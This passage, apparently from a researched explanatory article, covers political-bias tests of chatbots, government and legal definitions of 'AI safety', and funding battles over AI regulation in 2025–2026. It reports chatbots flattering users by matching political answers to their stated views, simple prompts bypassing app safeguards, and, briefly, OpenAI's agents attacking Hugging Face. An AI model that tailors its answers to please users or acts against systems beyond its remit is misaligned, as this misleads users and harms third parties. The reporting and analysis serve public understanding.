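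Anthropic published its test a month later, after President Trump had signed an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican health policy. A model scored well if it helped equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regarded the first four as similar.

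Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, whose verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models with the same political slant could give the same wrong verdict. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

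### Tests of 2026 models

Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, June 2026) tested six models. The newspaper asked them for 30-word answers to political questions that researchers had designed, and a reporter judged which side's arguments each answer contained. The results below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

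| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (Musk's xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The test was small. GPT-5.5's only purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, so there were probably about 30 questions. The 30-word limit also left little room to present both sides, although Gemini nearly always did.

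A chatbot's average slant can be misleading. Grok and Gemini both gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, by seven percentage points. But Gemini presented both sides almost every time, while Grok usually took a side, left or right depending on the question.

Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose only to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

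Törnberg and Schimmel think that, by default, the models answer as if a left-leaning researcher were asking. When they asked models which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even though the user had revealed nothing. They acknowledge that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produces its answers. But their results show that a model's lean on a questionnaire is a poor guide to the answers a conservative user will get.

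Timoneda tested whether chatbots adjust their political answers to the user's opinions, using 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their opinions in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 gave users answers close to their own opinions, whatever those were. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but it didn't adjust that position to match theirs. Grok 4.3 adjusted its answers for conservatives but not for liberals.

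All six systems Timoneda tested readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They were therefore capable of flattery, and those that didn't flatter users about abortion held back because of the subject. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers whatever the user thought.

In the most recent test, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections and told them to name one candidate. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%.

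Convovo tested the models through developer interfaces. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to recommend anyone, and OpenAI replied that most people use the apps. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, said that simple prompts could bypass the apps' safeguards. An app can therefore decline to recommend anyone even when its underlying model leans strongly to one side.

### Why the tests disagree

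Depending on the test, Grok has come out as one of the most even-handed models, as the most left-slanted, or as almost reliably Republican. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also finds the earlier evidence on Grok mixed. Some of the disagreement comes from testing different versions of Grok, but much of it comes from measuring different things.

Anthropic's test measures whether a model will help both political sides when they ask. A model could score 96% for even-handedness and still lean left in answers where it wasn't asked to argue a side. Hall and his colleagues showed people answers of that kind, and in their late summer 2025 run, Americans rated Grok as the most left-slanted of the major models.

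Questionnaires and forced choices can exaggerate a lean. A model that leans slightly towards one party's candidate in every race will pick that party every time, so its results will look the same as those of a model with a strong lean. The weakness of readers' ratings is that people judge an answer against their own idea of the political centre.

Refusal rates depend on what researchers count as a refusal. Anthropic reported that its models refused 3 to 5% of requests, whereas Timoneda found that, on abortion, a later Claude model abstained with nearly everyone except strong conservatives. Anthropic counted a response as a refusal if the model declined to help. Timoneda also counted balanced answers that took no position, which would be successes in Anthropic's test.

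### Safety training or training data

Most of these studies cannot show whether safety training caused the slant, because they tested finished products. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of what they do, so outsiders usually cannot trace a behaviour to one step in development.

To find the cause, researchers need to test the same model before and after each stage of training. Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of this kind by Shibani Santurkar and others, which found that models were more right-leaning after learning from raw text and moved left after further training. This suggests that the raw text doesn't fully explain the lean. But developers use the later training to make models helpful, harmless and truthful at once, and only the "harmless" part resembles what critics mean by safety. Fulay and colleagues isolated truthfulness and found that it could produce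 a lean by itself, but neither study isolated safety training.

A better experiment would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one would also learn from safety examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave left-leaning answers to 50% of questions before this training. If the figure rose to 65% in the copy without safety examples and 70% in the copy with them, safety training would account for 5 points of the second copy's 20-point increase. Researchers could then train separate copies on examples about weapons and examples about offensive speech, to see whether work on preventing catastrophes carries a political slant itself or only seems to because companies call both "safety".

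The indirect evidence is mixed. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya leaned left in the Washington Post's test. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many subjects because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their answers. If so, a chatbot can lean left even when its owner doesn't want it to. But Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models that companies keep private scored as more culturally progressive than models that anyone can download. Later training might explain this, but the two groups may also have learned from different text.

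### Grok and the removal of rules

Musk wanted to fix political slant by removing restrictions. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, by June 2024 he was leading an effort to redefine "AI safety" as removing the guardrails that stop models from producing offensive speech. He argued that AI should never learn to say false things, even when the truth is politically incorrect.

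In July 2025, after Musk pushed through hasty changes, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and expressed a range of extreme views. The Decoder blames Grok's racist and antisemitic statements on xAI's deliberate neglect of safety guidelines, combined with X users prompting it to make them.

The episode shows that having fewer rules does not make a chatbot neutral. A company that keeps or removes a rule against hateful speech is judging whether the extra freedom is worth the extra hatred, and either choice needs a defence. Fewer rules also did not make Grok consistently conservative, since Americans rated its answers on policy as the most left-slanted only weeks later.

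Two tests suggest that xAI has since steered Grok as well as loosening its rules. In the Washington Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's own, which The Decoder interprets as a sign of deliberate intervention. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version still adjusted its answers on abortion for conservatives but no longer did so for liberals. Neither result proves intent, but The Dossier's evidence against other companies is no stronger.

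### Christiano's warning

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worried that if companies used alignment techniques to make their products extremely inoffensive, people frustrated by those products would turn against alignment research meant to prevent catastrophe. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20%.

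An aligned system, in his sense, tries to do what its designers want, so Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers were a failure of alignment. If xAI deliberately gave Grok Musk's opinion on trans rights, that was a success. Alignment can therefore serve any politics, and people can object to a company's choices without objecting to the technique.

In a reply, the AI researcher Stephen Casper accepted the warning but objected to the idea that work on existential risk is separate from work on present systems. If researchers need to practise on today's chatbots, the problem is harder to avoid, because they can't easily keep their methods out of products that annoy people.

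Christiano was right that people would confuse the two. One commenter on his post already complained that alignment had come to mean "forcing AI to express the correct politics". The Dossier, a newsletter, treats fear of superintelligence as largely a distraction and those who want to halt AI as intellectual cover for censors. This is close to the conflation Christiano feared, but these two examples do not show how many people think this way.

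The backlash has been against chatbots' politics rather than against steering AI as such. Musk wanted a chatbot with different politics, and Trump issued an order asking for neutral ones. Developers can meet either demand only by controlling their models more precisely. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding the answers it wants, the same general method companies use to make chatbots inoffensive.

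## What happened to broad and narrow definitions in government

Critics of a broad definition expect it to attract political attacks that also damage uncontroversial work, such as efforts to prevent bioweapons. If they are right, a narrow definition should protect that work. Governments have tried both definitions since 2023, but their experience is only a rough test of this prediction because elections and industry opposition could have produced some of the same results.

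### The broad mandates of 2023

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the Bletchley meeting, the UK government acknowledged that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. It began with a broad one, "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", which included psychological and economic harms to individuals. But it restricted the summit mainly to misuse and loss of control, and wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best left to existing international processes and national governments.

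The UK government lists 28 countries and the European Union as signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United States. These governments disagree deeply about human rights, yet all of them affirmed that their protection "needs to be addressed". They also agreed that each country could classify risks according to its "national circumstances". This fits the complaint that a broad statement about AI can hide disagreement, although many other joint diplomatic statements do the same.

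Vice President Harris used a broader definition than the summit's organisers. In her speech in London on 1 November 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she acknowledged that people usually meant cyberattacks and bioweapons by "existential threats". She then described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, and about a father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Harris was therefore broadening "existential" as well as "safety", since none of these cases is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

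In the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would create standards for testing whether AI models were safe for public use. The US Department of Commerce published the institute's strategy in May 2024. Its two core principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Neither principle specifies which harms count as safety problems.

The British institute's mandate was more specific. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on everything from "bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government then listed four priorities for testing:

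- capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers
- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- weaknesses in a system's safeguards
- loss of control

The government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. A Conservative government wrote this mandate, so support for including work on bias did not come only from the left.

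### Britain drops bias

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse, such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The press release also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

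In his speech that day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle justified excluding bias by saying that the institute's staff were scientists and did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination: "They are not politicians – nor should they be." His reasoning is close to the critics' charge that a broad definition lets experts settle disputed values.

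Kyle has a point, because nobody can measure bias without choosing a definition of it. Suppose 80% of one group of loan applicants would repay and 60% of another group would. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To make the rates equal, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. Whether that would be fairer is partly a political question. Still, scientists could report both the approval rates and the model's mistakes and leave the choice to ministers. The institute's original mandate allowed for this, since its tests were never meant to declare a system "safe".

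Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament called *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 mandate, which included discrimination under one of its four priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since it began, also said it had focused on security from the start. Both may have been describing what the staff did rather than what ministers had asked them to do.

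Kyle did not propose that the government ignore bias, and his department ran a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, to support work on discrimination. In principle, this is the division of labour that Albergotti recommended. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had removed from the AI Security Institute's remit.

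The British case gives little support to the prediction about political attacks. Kyle didn't say that hostility to bias research had endangered the institute's other work, and he had several other reasons to change its name. Three days earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, Britain declined to sign the summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI because the statement lacked "practical clarity". Computing took this as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth. The press release about the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and the economy.

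A narrower remit did not end criticism either. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies' power, objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It warned that using frontier models for national security would itself create security risks. A focus on bias would not have provoked this complaint, which is about military AI.

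The institute stopped describing bias as one of its subjects, but it kept a broader range of work than its new name suggests. Kyle said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The institute also continued to study how chatbots affect society, supporting the persuasion experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026.

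### The American institute's new name

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, after the Trump administration had replaced Biden's. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced the change and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

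Lutnick's wording doesn't quite fit the critics' prediction. He called national security the cover for "censorship" and "regulations", rather than accusing officials of using "safety" as a cover for progressive politics, and he didn't mention bias or diversity. Many advocates of a narrow definition would consider national security the least political justification. "Censorship" may refer to work on disinformation, but "regulations" could apply to any rule that companies disliked, including one about bioweapons.

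Work on weapons continued. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The examples of demonstrable risks did not include loss of control, and an official who read "demonstrable" strictly might exclude the more speculative existential risks as well as social harms.

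Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw bipartisan support for it. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competition. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because CAISI kept the tests and also gained the job of promoting American industry. The tests matter more for the prediction, since the bioweapons work was continuing five months into a hostile administration even though the broad mandate was gone.

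In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which combined a narrow safety measure with a broad package. The narrow measure, which Harris had promised, required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. Tech Policy Press describes the order as covering everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. It calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can use together without agreeing on its exact definition. That made the order attractive to a coalition, but it also put all the coalition's measures in one document. Since the revocation, CAISI has relied on voluntary agreements.

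Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is the best example of the danger critics predicted, but the order's breadth may not have been the cause. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". An order that dealt only with bioweapons would also have imposed duties on companies, and a president opposed to regulation might have revoked it too.

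### The order against "woke AI"

Trump made his clearest attack on progressive values in AI in an order on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI". Like Harris, Trump used "existential" for a threat other than human extinction. His examples include an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, and the misgendering question that The Dossier had used against "AI safety".

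The order never mentions "AI safety", however. It is about what chatbots and image generators produce, and it covers only models that the federal government buys. It requires them to follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality** means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless a user asks for them or can easily see them.

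The order is milder than its title suggests. A company can meet the disclosure part of the second principle by publishing documents such as its system prompt, without revealing the model itself, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. However, a company that breaks its contract and does not fix the breach must pay the cost of removing its model.

The two principles can conflict. Trump's definition of DEI includes building concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into a model. But psychologists and economists have studied both, and a model that accurately summarised their evidence would follow the first principle while possibly violating the second. Someone has to decide when such a summary counts as ideological.

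The backlash affected safety policy more directly through the Action Plan, published the same day. The plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its voluntary guidance for companies, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

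The framework counts against the view that careful naming would prevent such attacks. NIST used "safe" much as safety engineers do, and listed it separately from "fair – with harmful bias managed" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Trump's officials attacked the framework anyway. A critic of bundling could reply that NIST still put fairness and safety in one document, but the remedy for that would be separate documents or agencies, not a narrower definition of "safety".

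The framework has survived despite its breadth. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the government to preserve the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They liked having a "common language" and pointed out that companies had invested heavily in using the framework. They expected only "targeted modifications". NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan.

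Trump's officials also kept some social harms on their agenda. The US government's plan called for a research hub on how AI affects workers and for money to retrain people who lose their jobs. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The law covers part of the harm Harris described in London when she spoke of abusive partners.

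The plan even gave CAISI a new task involving political content, which was to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. This requires testers to judge which answers are propaganda, though many Americans would support it. The administration objected to work on particular values and social harms, but it did not restrict government testers to studying physical danger.

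Although the plan attacked DEI, it gave considerable support to research that people worried about extinction also want. It proposed a programme on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, tests of advanced models for weapons and cyber risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This could mean the narrow agenda is politically safer, as critics predicted. It also shows that several years of being grouped with bias and disinformation had not made it unacceptable to Republicans in the White House.

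### Broad and narrow laws

Some AI laws cover only catastrophes, while others cover discrimination. The first entry in the table, a White House document, was guidance rather than law. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all concern the developers of the most powerful models.

| Measure | Scope of harm | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Broad: unsafe systems, discrimination, loss of privacy | The White House issued it as non-binding guidance | October 2022 |
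| Colorado's AI Act | Social: discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | The governor signed it with reservations; legislators postponed its start in 2025 | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Broad: health, safety and fundamental rights, with extra duties for the most powerful models | In force, but the EU has postponed major parts | August 2024 |
| California's SB 1047 | Narrow: mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | The governor vetoed it | September 2024 |
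| California's SB 53 | Narrow: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The governor signed it | September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Narrow: catastrophic harm from the most powerful models | The governor signed it; it takes effect in January 2027 | December 2025 |

Shortly before the veto, Tech Policy Press compared SB 1047 with the Blueprint and concluded that a model could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. A small lending model that discriminated by race would have raised no concern under SB 1047, because it could not cause mass casualties. A large model that treated everyone equally might satisfy the Blueprint's rules on discrimination and still help someone build a weapon.

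The two Californian bills make the most useful comparison, because they had the same main author and went to the same governor. Both covered a narrow range of harms, so that range cannot explain why Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. The burden on companies is a better explanation. SB 1047, which much of the industry fought, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

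Newsom's veto message is some evidence against the view that a narrow scope protects a bill from political opposition. He objected that SB 1047 considered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted a law to consider whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He may have had other motives, but part of his stated case against the bill was that it was too narrow.

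A broad law has survived in Europe. The EU AI Act bans some uses and puts strict duties on AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Companies complained about the burden, and the EU responded by delaying the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Legislators delayed the duties to reduce costs for companies, not because they had decided that discrimination was an improper subject for a law on AI.

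Colorado gives the prediction more support. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to give false answers. No narrow law received that criticism. But the task force could also challenge narrow laws, and the administration's general complaint was that companies would have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Trump also told the officials drafting a proposal for a national law to leave alone states' child-safety rules, which deal with social harms.

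So laws that cover discrimination attract a kind of attack that laws about bioweapons don't. A narrow law can avoid that attack, but the advantage is limited because companies and governors can still oppose the law for its cost. Six measures from different places also can't show how large the advantage is. The EU's party system and constitutional traditions differ from Colorado's, and Colorado's law affects many employers and lenders that would never train a frontier model.

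### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 shows how little control advocates have over what their opponents call "woke". Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, defended the limit on weapons on engineering safety grounds, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough to control them without a human. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was about political rights, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would cover both limits if the aim is to prevent harm. A definition restricted to catastrophes would cover the weapons more easily than the surveillance. Neither limit concerned diversity or offensive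 speech.

On 27 February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a measure designed for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. Hegseth had already linked ideology and usage limits in a strategy memo that January, rejecting models with DEI-inspired "tuning" and then models whose usage policies limited lawful military work.

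In this case, the government did the bundling. Anthropic had named its two limits precisely, as Aguirre advises, but this did not protect it. The episode fits Krueger's claim that opponents use the association with wokeness to dismiss other concerns. Someone who blames the broad definition could answer that the association would have been less useful to Trump if companies had never made chatbots that lectured people about misgendering. That may be true, but the Pentagon, a large customer, also did not want a supplier to limit what it could do, and it would have had that reason to object even if nobody had ever used "AI safety" to mean fairness.

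### The scientific report and the White House accord

Governments still had not settled on one meaning of "safety" in 2026. The countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UK government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The 2025 edition had a section on bias. The 2026 edition, published that February, is narrower because it has no separate section on bias, but it is not limited to catastrophes. It still covers manipulation, lost jobs and threats to human autonomy, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

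American policy changed again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic, which Trump had called woke seven months earlier, was among the signatories.

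These terms concern who checks a company's work more than which harms the checkers should look for. An auditor might examine whether agents can escape from a test, whether a model helps with weapons, or whether it discriminates. Companies and officials who disagree about how much each of these matters could all sign the terms, much as China and the United States both signed at Bletchley. Unlike at Bletchley, an auditor eventually has to write down what was tested. If the reports are published, readers can see which definition each company used.

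By the autumn, some officials were replacing the term "AI" rather than "safety". On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to limit the damage, with comments due by 18 December. Its announcement used "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, although an earlier edition of the guide had used "AI". The agency gave no reason for the change, but the wording matches the title of Trump's accord. Most of the systems that companies must defend from such attacks are not superintelligent by any usual definition, and the engineers who defend them will do much the same work under the new name.

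## Funding records and the 2026 campaigns for and against AI safety

Some critics judge "AI safety" by who funds it. Financial records can show that a donor has an interest in a message, and records of shared donors, staff or plans can show that groups worked together. Neither kind of record can show that the message is false. The farmers' union, for example, could gain from its flood warning and still be right. Funding is a reason to check a claim more carefully, and both sides of this dispute are well funded.

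### Philanthropists

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best-known funder of work on existential risk. It distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy also paid, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

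*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face and runs on a $36 million grant. As its title suggests, the next wave of money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. This gives some safety groups a mixed interest, because they may campaign for rules that would slow AI companies while their donors gain if those companies prosper.

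AI ethics, like work on extinction risk, has wealthy supporters. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford. Ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI in November 2023, and in October 2025 a coalition led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network pledged $500 million over five years. These pledges also cover work outside AI ethics, so they don't show how much the field receives.

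### Lobbyists and super PACs

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Anthropic spends less than the largest technology companies but more than OpenAI. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's spending rose to nearly $2 million in the second quarter, when it lobbied on subjects including safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

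Two opposing networks of super PACs put much larger sums into the 2026 elections. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter regulation, with one national framework | Stronger safeguards, with states free to add their own |
| Launch | August 2025 | Some months later |
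| Raised by the lead super PAC | $75.5 million by 31 March 2026 | $4.9 million by 30 September 2026 |
| Total claimed by the organisers | More than $140 million (April 2026) | More than $80 million (June 2026) |

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* compiles the super PACs' receipts from their Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Four people gave Leading the Future nearly all of its $75.5 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the Brockmans later dropped plans for a second gift of $25 million, and that Greg Brockman explained the decision by calling the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI.

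On the other side, six Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of Public First's $4.9 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. But most of the money in that super PAC's network is in an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit puts its own total at $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million, and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that the company prohibited using its money on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's educational work frees other gifts for campaigning.

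Both networks make their money hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs while campaigning for AI companies to be more open. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, has complained to the FEC that two of Leading the Future's super PACs sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

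Supporters of safeguards had spent about $39 million on federal candidates by 20 October 2026, compared with about $34 million by the opposing Leading the Future network, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. About $15 million of the $39 million supported Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI safety rules, in one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and he lost by 39% to 35%.

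These records show strong financial interests on both sides, so they don't support the simple claim that "the AI industry" pays for alarm. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines both sides' money into a total of over $180 million from AI companies and donors. That total helps show how much access the industry can buy, but it obscures that much of the money paid for opposing campaigns.

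### Did Anthropic want rules that would hurt its rivals?

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get regulation to serve their interests instead of the public's. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

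According to this argument, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing rules that it can easily afford to follow but its smaller future competitors can't.

Amodei replied a week later with a post that highlighted Anthropic's cooperation with the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties.

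The exemption is a good answer for start-ups. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $5 million would lose all of it, but SB 53 wouldn't apply to it. The same cost would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The law could therefore still favour the largest developers over those just above the threshold, though losing 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive anyone out of business.

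New York chose a similar threshold for its RAISE Act. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, as signed in 2024, would have burdened many more small firms, because it covered companies that use AI to hire or lend as well as those that build it. It exempted the smallest firms from only some duties. Sacks's argument was mainly about laws on catastrophe, and these burden small firms less than Colorado's law on social harms would have.

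Small firms could also suffer indirectly. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies let anyone download, and those companies might stop releasing such models if a law made them afraid of being sued. That was a reasonable worry about SB 1047, but it applies much less to SB 53.

The capture argument is stronger against some later proposals. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. If the leading companies all agreed to slow down, each could spend less without falling behind the others. Whether this would hurt smaller rivals depends on the terms. A limit on only the most advanced models would give rivals time to catch up, whereas a licensing system might keep them out.

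### Jacob Coxon resigns

Amodei made that proposal four days after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. On 8 September, Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone, and put the chance of this in the next decade at more than 10%.

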